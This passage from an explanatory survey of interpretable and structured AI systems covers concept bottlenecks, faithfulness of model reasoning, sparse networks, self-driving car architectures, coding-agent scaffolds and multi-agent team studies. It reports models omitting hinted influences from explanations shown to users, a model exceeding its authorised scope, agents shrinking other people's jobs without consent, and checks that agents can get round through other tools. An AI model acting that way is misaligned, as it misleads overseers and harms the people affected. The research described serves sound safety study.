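The simplest remedy is to round every score to yes or no. A score with two decimal places can take 101 values and a rounded one only two, which leaves much less room for hidden information, although many yes-or-no values together can still describe an image in detail. Rounding also lowers accuracy. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) found that models with rounded concepts started far behind and improved slowly when a user corrected only a few concepts, but did well if the user corrected most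 of them. It proposes keeping the unrounded scores and penalising extra information in them during training. With that penalty, accuracy rose steadily as the researchers corrected each group of concepts.

*Concept Flow Models* (2026) instead arranges the concepts in a hierarchy, so each decision can use only a few of them. This reduced how much a model could gain from random concepts, but a model using them still reached 75 percent accuracy.

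A low leakage score can also be misleading. Parisini and colleagues measure leakage as how much more a predicted concept reveals about the answer than the concept's true value does. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) applied this measure to four designs. One had almost no leakage because it predicted the answer from the image and not from its concepts. An auditor who relied on the leakage score would therefore have picked the model whose answers depended least on its concepts.

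Mateo Espinosa Zarlenga of Oxford thinks trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake. For *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026), he trained two bird classifiers with only 22 concepts. The first, designed to prevent leakage, identified 47.6 percent of the birds. The second had 500 additional unnamed values and identified 73.3 percent. Its training penalized wrong answers after all the named concepts had been corrected, and it responded well to corrections. For each species, the five values that most influenced its answer included, on average, 4.3 of the five concepts that mattered most in the first model. He argues that because real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, a partial explanation from an accurate model is better than one from a model that is wrong half the time.

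This is a good argument if the user mainly wants accurate predictions, but an auditor also has to know what the unnamed values represent. In the cancer example, they might represent whether the cancer has spread or which hospital took the biopsy.

Even with the training penalty, correcting only some of the concepts, as most users would, can make predictions worse than correcting none. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, trained bird classifiers with 80 different sets of 50 concepts and corrected the concepts one at a time, in 512 random orders. With Espinosa Zarlenga's penalty, correcting all 50 usually helped. But in 91.2 percent of the sequences, the predictions were at some point worse than with no corrections.

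This can happen because the second part learns to rely on the first part's mistakes. If the first part regularly misses both the red wing and the hooked beak of one species, the second part can learn to recognise the species from that pair of errors. Correcting only the wing then produces a combination that didn't appear in training. Verghese and colleagues added a penalty for any single correction that makes the prediction worse, which reduced the share of sequences with a harmful stage to 51.4 percent and made the remaining harm much smaller. Accuracy stayed at about 78 percent. A user who corrects one concept still can't be sure of improving the answer.

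### A language model with 33,000 concepts

Guide Labs, an AI company, has built a concept bottleneck into a language model. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe using software to label more than a trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of training text with about 33,000 named concepts. Their model, Steerling-8B, calculates each possible token's score as an exact sum of contributions from these concepts, from about three times as many unnamed concepts that it learns for itself, and from a remainder that nobody has interpreted.

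Steerling-8B came within about 10 percent of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing. This is strong evidence that a concept layer need not make a language model much less capable. But that layer includes the unnamed concepts and the remainder. Madsen and colleagues kept the remainder because the model lost too much ability when they removed it. They report that the concepts accounted for about 88 percent of the total size of the contributions, but this figure includes unnamed concepts, so it doesn't show how much of an answer a person could read.

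The named concepts did not always control the output either. When the researchers tried to strengthen individual concepts late in the main training run, about a third stayed inactive at every setting. They later added a training phase to address this.

### Whether people use the concepts

Even when a list of concepts reflects a model's real reasoning, it helps only if people check it. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) asked 705 people either to identify fraudulent emails or to distinguish two species of sparrow. The model used six concepts for each task and was right on 80 percent of items.

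| Help from the model | Emails judged correctly | Birds identified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Its answer | 81% | 79% |
| Its answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Its answer and concepts that people could change | 83% | 83% |

The differences between the three kinds of help were too small to be statistically significant. The more important result for an audit is that the concepts helped people notice the model's mistakes. Of the emails the model got wrong, people who saw only its answer judged 55 percent correctly, and people who also saw the concepts judged 68 percent correctly.

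About a third of the participants who could change the concepts never did. When identifying sparrows, those who made changes were right 86 percent of the time, significantly more often than people who saw only the answer. They may have been more careful to begin with, although Bogani and colleagues point out that excluding the inactive users made no such difference for emails. It is easier to check whether a bird has a striped chest than whether an email creates "time pressure", so people may have had more reason to trust their corrections in the sparrow task.

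### Splitting a question and grading the steps

Language models can write their reasoning steps in ordinary sentences, and Ought's proposal to supervise the process relies on such steps. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) tested whether splitting a question into smaller ones makes the steps more faithful, meaning that they actually led to the answer. It compared three methods. In chain-of-thought prompting, the model writes out its reasoning before answering. In the second method, the model writes smaller questions and answers them in one continuous text. In factored decomposition, the model answers each smaller question in a separate session and then combines the results.

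Separate sessions matter when something in the original question could bias the answer. Suppose a user asks whether more people live in Australia's capital than in Iceland, and adds that the answer is surely no. A model that sees the whole question can produce population figures that fit the user's opinion. If it receives only "How many people live in Canberra?" in a separate session, that opinion can't influence its answer.

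Factored decomposition produced the most faithful reasoning and the least accurate answers, and the second method came between the other two on both measures. The experiment used one model and four question-answering tasks, so the loss in accuracy may differ in size for today's much stronger models. But the gain in faithfulness and the loss in accuracy probably have a common cause, since separate sessions also remove context that would help with the answer.

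Developers can also reward sound steps during training instead of only correct final answers. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared the two methods on school mathematics problems. Both gave similar numbers of correct answers, but the models needed feedback on steps, or a learned imitation of it, to get the reasoning right as well. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI worked with harder competition problems. People marked about 800,000 steps in model-written solutions, and the team used the marks to train a model to grade solutions step by step. When this grader chose among many attempts at each problem, it was correct 78 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a grader trained only on final answers.

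These results show that feedback on steps can improve the written solution, but not that the model got its answer from those steps, because the graders marked the text and not the computation behind it. Mathematics also suits this method unusually well, since a competent reader can tell whether a step is valid, whereas someone reading a business plan might not be able to.

### Reasons that the model leaves out

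One way to test written reasoning is to tamper with it. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers cut a model's reasoning short, inserted mistakes or reworded it. If changing a number halfway through a calculation doesn't change the result, the result probably didn't come from that calculation. The faithfulness of the reasoning varies with the model and the task. One comparison found that models trained to reason at length were much more faithful than others, but it used only one kind of misleading hint.

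In another kind of test, researchers add a hint to a question that might change the answer, such as a suggestion that the user prefers option B, and check whether the model mentions it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) tested 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on 498 multiple-choice questions with six kinds of misleading hint. These models write a long "thinking" text before a shorter answer for the user. In 10,506 cases, a model gave the wrong answer that the hint pointed to.

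In 55.4 percent of these cases, the thinking text referred to the hint but the answer shown to the user did not. The rate ranged from 19.6 to 94.7 percent across models. The hint may not have caused all 10,506 answers, since a model could have made the same mistake without it. But the result shows that an auditor who sees only the final explanation can miss a relevant influence that the model wrote in its thinking text.

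Access to the thinking text helps an auditor, who can investigate any hint it mentions, but a hint it doesn't mention may still have affected the answer. Developers can also accidentally make the text less useful as evidence. Google reported in October 2026 that penalising what a model writes in its reasoning can make the writing less informative.

### Networks with most connections removed

All these methods leave the computation between the readable steps opaque. Another approach simplifies the network itself. In a weight-sparse transformer, training forces most of the weights to zero, so each unit connects to only a few others. Researchers can then look for a circuit, the smallest part of the network that can do a particular task by itself.

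*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) found that the circuits in sparse networks were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense networks that predicted text about equally well. Removing only the circuit for a task severely damaged performance on that task. This is stronger evidence than a written explanation can provide, because it shows that the part people read was both sufficient and necessary for the task.

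*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tried to explain single weights, and succeeded for a substantial share of the nonzero weights in sparse networks but not in dense ones. Even in a sparse network, one weight can belong to many circuits and do something different in each, so an explanation that is right for one task may be incomplete for the whole network. Hidden interactions of the same kind made XCON's rules hard to maintain.

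Sparse networks have much greater drawbacks than a concept layer. They keep only some of the ability to model language, and they need far more compute to train and run than dense networks of equal ability. The experiments have used small models trained on material such as code and simple stories. Researchers have also trained sparse networks alongside existing dense ones, with "bridges" that translate between their internal values. This might eventually let people study a capable network through a more readable one.

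### When an auditor can rely on the readable part

A readable interface is well suited to the version of MYCIN in which a neural network passes "gram-negative" and "rod" to hand-written rules as plain values. Nobody trained the rules on the network's scores, so a score such as 0.63 cannot have acquired a special meaning in them. A laboratory technician can check both values against the microscope slide, and anyone can follow how changing "rod" to "round" changes which rules fire. The auditor would still lack the reasons behind the rules, as Clancey found, and the system would do badly wherever the list of values left out something important.

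Developers can try to recover that lost accuracy by training the second part on the raw scores or adding unnamed values beside the named ones. The auditor would see the same screen, but the named values might no longer explain the decision. To check, the developers would have to replace the named concepts with meaningless ones, correct the original concepts one at a time, and measure how often the answer changes when only the unnamed values change. If the meaningless concepts work just as well, or corrections often make the answer worse, the interface looks readable but doesn't show how the system reached its decision.

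What an auditor needs from written reasoning depends on the purpose of the audit. People can trust an argument they can verify from start to finish, such as a Lean proof, even if the model reached its answer some other way. But an auditor who wants to predict what the system will do in the next case needs to know what actually caused its answer, and a correct argument does not show this if the model did not use it to reach that answer.

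## Deployed systems that combine fixed structure with learned parts

Most concept bottlenecks and sparse networks are research models. Companies that run self-driving cars and coding agents have had to decide how much readable structure to keep in products people use every day, and they have revised that decision as learned components improved.

### Self-driving cars: from many modules to a few networks

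The classical design for a self-driving car has separate modules for perception (what is around the car), prediction (what other road users will do) and planning (where the car should go). In early systems, a programmer chose what information each module passed on. For instance, a module might describe another vehicle by its type, speed and whether its turn signal was on.

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project in 2009, used many small models in its early years, such as one for detecting pedestrians and another for traffic lights. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls this approach "modular spaghetti" that becomes unmaintainable at scale. XCON's maintainers had a similar problem with rules, so replacing rules with learned models does not remove hidden interactions if the system still has many small parts.

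The records that modules exchanged also left out information. In Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, says nobody can list a set of variables sufficient for good driving. For example, a pedestrian's position and speed don't show which way the pedestrian is looking.

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a design with three large networks. One combines data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with lasers) to locate objects quickly. A slower one, trained using Google's Gemini model, interprets unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside a clear lane. The third uses both outputs to predict what other road users will do and propose a path for the car. The networks exchange long lists of learned numbers, but they also produce a readable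 description of the objects and the road. A separate validation layer checks each proposed path.

Waymo trains these networks together, so an error in the final path can lead to changes in all three. Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov points out that this approach, called end-to-end training, is compatible with having modules.

Tesla removed more of its structure. Its AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, said that the company had preferred explicit modules because they were easier to debug, but that "codifying human values was really difficult". *A Debate About the Soul of Autonomous Driving* also quotes his objection that the interfaces between perception, prediction and planning were ill-defined. In version 12 of FSD, a single network replaced over 300,000 lines of C++ code for driving on city streets, according to release notes quoted in Electrek's *Tesla finally releases FSD v12, its last hope for self-driving*.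 Fortune (2025) reports that Tesla made the same change for highways at the end of September 2024.

With learning, Tesla's programmers did not have to describe every roundabout, but the system could also lose rules that were easy to write. In a 2023 demonstration reported by InsideEVs, a car running version 12 slowed at a stop sign but did not stop completely. Elluswamy said that only 0.5 percent of human drivers stop fully. A network that imitates people will tend to copy their incomplete stops. The legal rule is short, stable and published, so it suits hand-written software, as tax rules still do.

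### Whether the car's fixed parts limit it

Waymo's validation layer is meant to limit the driving network by checking its proposed paths against traffic laws and the physics of the car's motion. It can reject a path that breaks a limit or risks a collision. However, the layer is partly learned, and the network that proposes paths also produces signals for validating them. If the perception network misses a cyclist, the proposed path and the check may both fail to account for the cyclist. Their agreement would then be weak evidence of safety, like agreement between two fault detectors that read the same sensor. The layer's independence depends on whether it does any sensing of its own, which Waymo does not specify in either of its two accounts.

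Engineers can find perception errors by comparing the readable list of objects with what was on the road. The list doesn't fully explain the car's choice of path, because the planning network also receives the learned numbers. Motional, another self-driving company, has worked with MIT on its Concept-Wrapper Network, which translates a driving network's internal state into concepts that people can understand. This gives people a record of the network's reasoning but does not by itself stop a dangerous manoeuvre.

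According to a reader's comment on Understanding AI's article, Comma.ai's driver-assistance system uses a much simpler check, in which a separate safety processor inspects the data passing between the learned system and the car. Such a processor can block a command without any model of why the network produced it, but it can enforce only limits on the commands themselves. It could therefore allow a steering command that is within those limits but points the car at a pedestrian.

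Waymo and Tesla no longer have to encode most driving skill by hand. Coverage gaps remain because a car can encounter situations unlike the data its network was trained on. Changing how the cars drive now requires collecting data, retraining and retesting. Waymo also has to keep its detailed maps current, though it has automated much of that work.

### What crash data can say about the designs

There is good evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than people do. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, a study by the American insurers' research institute IIHS, compared about 50 million driverless miles with human driving in the same places and found that Waymo's rate of crashes serious enough to report to the police was 68 percent lower. The rate ranged from 76 percent lower in Phoenix to 4 percent higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo's own analysis of more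 than 270 million miles through June 2026 found 82 percent fewer crashes that caused injuries.

Tesla has much less driverless experience. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a critic's analysis of federal reports, counts 24 crashes up to September 2026 in nearly 2 million miles without a safety monitor in the car, or about 12 per million miles. The IIHS study's 64 driverless Waymo crashes in 50 million miles come to about 1.3 per million, but comparing the two rates would be misleading because the institute left out minor crashes and Tesla's count includes them. *Tesla Robotaxi caused no crashes or accidents in a month* (Alvarez, 2026) reports that in both incidents between mid-June and mid-July, a human driver had hit a stationary Tesla. In five of the 43 crashes since July 2025, a total that includes those with a monitor aboard, a remote operator was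 driving the car.

Even a fair comparison of crash rates would not isolate the effect of the software's structure. Waymo's cars have lidar, radar and detailed maps, and according to Quartz (2026), they drive only on pre-mapped urban roads. The IIHS data also end in 2024, a year before Waymo described its three-network design. To measure the value of the validation layer, engineers would have to test the same driving network with and without it, on the same routes and with the same sensors.

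Waymo says it has tried purely end-to-end systems. Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice president of onboard software, told Axios that they could not meet the company's safety standard at the scale on which it operates (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). His account is relevant because Waymo has tried both designs, but he gave no figures, and Axios points out that stricter standards would favour Waymo's long head start. So far, competition has not forced Waymo, the industry's leader, to give up its readable outputs and separate check.

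### Coding agents: a model inside a loop

A coding agent is a language model inside a scaffold, also called a harness. The scaffold gives the model a task and a list of tools, and the model replies with a request, such as running a program's tests. The scaffold checks whether the request is allowed and, if so, carries it out and adds the result to the conversation. This repeats until the model stops requesting tools. R1 worked in a similar cycle, with working memory in place of the conversation, but a rule-matching engine chose the next step instead of a learned model.

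The model supplies the knowledge of programming, so the scaffold's developers don't have to interview programmers and write down how to fix each kind of bug. They do have to maintain the tools, permissions and instructions. Denying the model permission to use a tool prevents an action only if no other tool can perform it. For example, an agent forbidden to use its file-editing tool can still change a file by running a command, unless the scaffold or the operating system blocks that too.

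In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published about 500,000 lines of source code for its coding agent, Claude Code, by including a debugging file in a routine update (Axios, *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code*, 2026). In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, Marcus described a 3,167-line file, print.ts, as the program's central kernel. He argued that it did pattern matching in the style of classical symbolic AI because Anthropic could not trust a language model to do it reliably. In a post reproduced by traeai, he also cited code interpreters, tool use and symbolic scaffolds as support for his long-held view that deep learning needs neurosymbolic methods.

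Marcus is right that the product is more than a neural network and that its explicit code does useful work. The objection is that his definition of "symbolic" makes the claim too easy to satisfy, since nearly all software, including an ordinary website's, matches patterns and follows explicit conditions. Responding to an earlier version of the argument, a commenter in the discussion *o3 and Grok 4 accidentally vindicate neurosymbolic AI* said that if giving a language model Python counts, AI companies have been "winning" by Marcus's standard since 2022.

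The comparison with expert systems depends more on what the code contains. A rule such as "ask before deleting a file" controls the model's access to the computer, whereas "if the program leaks memory, inspect these functions first" would encode programming expertise. Writing thousands of rules of the second kind would bring back the work of encoding knowledge by hand. Claude Code's success supports combining a model with explicit controls, but it is not evidence that hand-written expertise can scale. Stockfish's developers made a similar division when they kept explicit search and deleted the hand-written formula for evaluating chess positions.

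### Whether better models need less scaffold

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a rare comparison of the same model in two scaffolds. The ARC-AGI-3 test puts an AI in unfamiliar interactive environments without stating the rules or the goal, so it has to explore, remember and plan. In the standard scaffold, the model selects which notes to carry forward. The other scaffold, a "provider adapter", preserves the model's opaque reasoning state between requests and condenses long conversations.

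| Model | Standard set-up | With the adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |

Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, also stresses that GPT-6.2 Astra needed the adapter to get a perfect score. The adapter's advantage fell from 37.2 points to 29.7 between the two models, but this doesn't show that the newer model depended less on memory, because the score with the adapter was already almost perfect and any improvement on the standard set-up had to narrow the gap.

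Better models clearly mattered too. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* reported a record of only 1.5 percent in mid-2026, and no comparable improvement in the standard set-up explains the rise to 62.7 percent a few months later.

The more successful set-up is harder for an auditor to inspect, because it replaces the standard set-up's readable notes with an adapter that preserves a state people can't read. Testing GPT-6 Astra also cost less with the adapter, about $19,000 compared with $26,000, so a company choosing on performance and price would have no reason to prefer the readable notes.

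GPT-6 Astra turned some environments into compact symbolic descriptions, using a shorthand it had developed to do so. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called this vindicating but said the main unknown was how robust the ability was. A model that writes its own symbols needs no knowledge engineer, but an auditor would have to test those symbols in the same way as the named concepts in a bottleneck.

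There is no good measure of whether scaffolds are growing overall. Claude Code's half a million lines are a count from one day, and many of them may have nothing to do with limiting the model. Scaffolds still need changing even when the model improves. OpenAI was still developing its scaffold when it released GPT-6 Astra, and *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the new model and an updated version of Codex, the company's coding agent, together completed tasks on one web-browsing benchmark 1.9 times as fast as before.

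The same announcement gives some reason to think better models need fewer restrictions. It reports a test of whether a model would exceed its authorised scope when a task was difficult or impossible. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 percent of cases without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. But a model that stayed within its scope in every test case could still exceed it in another, whereas a working access control makes the forbidden action unavailable.

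The clearest pattern in these systems is that developers removed much of the code that described roads or chess positions when networks did the job better, but kept explicit code for running tools, managing memory and checking actions. Better models can make this explicit code more important because they act for longer without help.

### Nine safe agents and an unsafe program

Developers also divide work among several agents, each with its own task and its own copy of the model. This looks like a good bounded design because each agent has a stated role and readable messages. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested whether a team behaved as safely as one agent running the same model.

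In their main experiment, agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents had 400 synthetic patient records to learn from, and the researchers tested the finished program on another 100, including 28 sepsis cases. Treatment cost $4,000 per patient and discharge $500. The agents' instructions were to catch at least 95 percent of sepsis cases while keeping the average cost below about $1,000.

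No program could meet both goals. Catching 95 percent meant treating at least 27 of every 100 patients, and even treating only those 27 would cost (27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500)/100 = $1,445 per patient. The agents had to decide which goal to sacrifice. In one condition, a single agent did the whole job, and in the other, a manager divided the work into eight modules and gave each to a different coding agent.

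With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models tested, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's, so it missed about 16 or 17 more patients out of 28. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only 1 to 5 for the other two models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A company therefore can't predict a team's safety from how capable its model is or how the team did on another task.

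The main explanation was diffusion of responsibility. An agent assigned one module often did not run the complete program, and if it saw that patients would come to harm, it might treat the problem as somebody else's. Each agent followed its instructions, but none was assigned to make the whole program safe. This gap leaves interactions between modules hidden, even if each module passes its own tests.

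Srinivasan and colleagues used another model to read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the complete program, discovered harm and tried to fix it. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on average. When the analysis controlled for these three behaviours, the difference fell to about 4 points and was no longer statistically significant. This supports the explanation, although the researchers did not randomly assign the behaviours, and the model reading the transcripts had access to each run's outcome. The link was weaker for the news recommender.

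Group chat and mutual review did not reliably close the gap, even when reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy combined two changes:

- The manager wrote a safety specification for the whole system and gave it to every agent.
- One agent became the safety lead, responsible for the finished program and allowed to change any module.

The lead restored testing and repair. The document had little effect on either, and seems to have made agents more cautious within their own modules. Together they raised the sepsis score by an average of 32 points over the ordinary team. Encoding took almost no human effort because the model wrote the specification itself. But both remedies were instructions, so they influenced what agents did but could not prevent the release of an unsafe program.

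### Agents that work for different people

The agents in those teams shared a goal. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied teams in which each agent serves a different person and all of them need the same limited resource. They compared these teams with a single coordinator serving everyone, across 77 scenarios in four settings. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 5 in three of those settings, with agents that could message one another.

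| Shared resource | Separate agents | One coordinator | Separate agents with the best remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight computing budget | 30% of the best possible value | 64% | Better than the coordinator in groups of 4 and 8, with a lead told to rank jobs by value |
| Queue for adding code before a release | 81% of the best possible value | 92% | 97%, with a lead, a stated priority order and an instruction to drop the last item |
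| Full clinic calendar | 70.5% of urgent patients booked in time, with the displaced patient rebooked | 84.3% | 95.3%, with stricter booking instructions |

In the computing task, larger teams contained more agents that did nothing. For Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66 percent in teams of four to 10 percent in teams of sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents, by contrast, stopped or shrank other people's jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Runs with such interference usually scored higher, so a high total score doesn't rule out behaviour that users would object to.

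In the clinic, Opus 5's agents did better with only shared patient notes and the calendar than when they could also message each other. Even when an agent had all the facts about an urgent patient, it often booked a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. The remedy was to instruct agents not to delay urgent patients this way, to act on information from relatives, and to finish booking before ending the call.

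In the fourth setting, which covered group food orders and travel bookings, one person made a special request. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the teams did. In nearly all the team runs, someone had sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had the message in its context in only 47 to 67 percent of cases. A log of sent messages would therefore mislead an auditor about what the agent knew when it acted.

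### Why testing each agent is not enough

Agents can also fail together because they are too similar. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) gave people and AI agents the same traffic warning. Of 240 people, 129 averaged less than 60 minutes, but none of the agents did. Avoiding a road that may be crowded is sensible for one driver, but if every driver runs the same model and reacts the same way, they crowd the other road and leave the first underused.

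*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) isolates this effect more precisely. Nine agents had to divide their requests between services with limited capacity, and each received a number with its instructions. The nine numbers were the same in some groups and differed in others. Both conditions used the same full set of prompts, grouped differently. In two of the models, agents also chose each service at nearly the same overall rate in both conditions, but the two kinds of group completed markedly different amounts of work.

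Testing the agents one at a time could not have revealed that difference, because each agent received the same prompts in both conditions. To find this interaction, the developers would have to test whole groups and vary what their members had in common.

A fixed rule can prevent some of these failures if it applies when agents act on the world. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed food orders and bookings with a check that blocked the purchase until the agent had read its pending messages. Opus 5's teams then honoured the request in 73 percent of runs, compared with 46 percent when the researchers reran them without the check. Allowing only a lead agent to make the purchase barely helped, at 47 percent. The check needed no knowledge of food or travel. It stopped agents from buying before they had read their messages, but they could still ignore the request.
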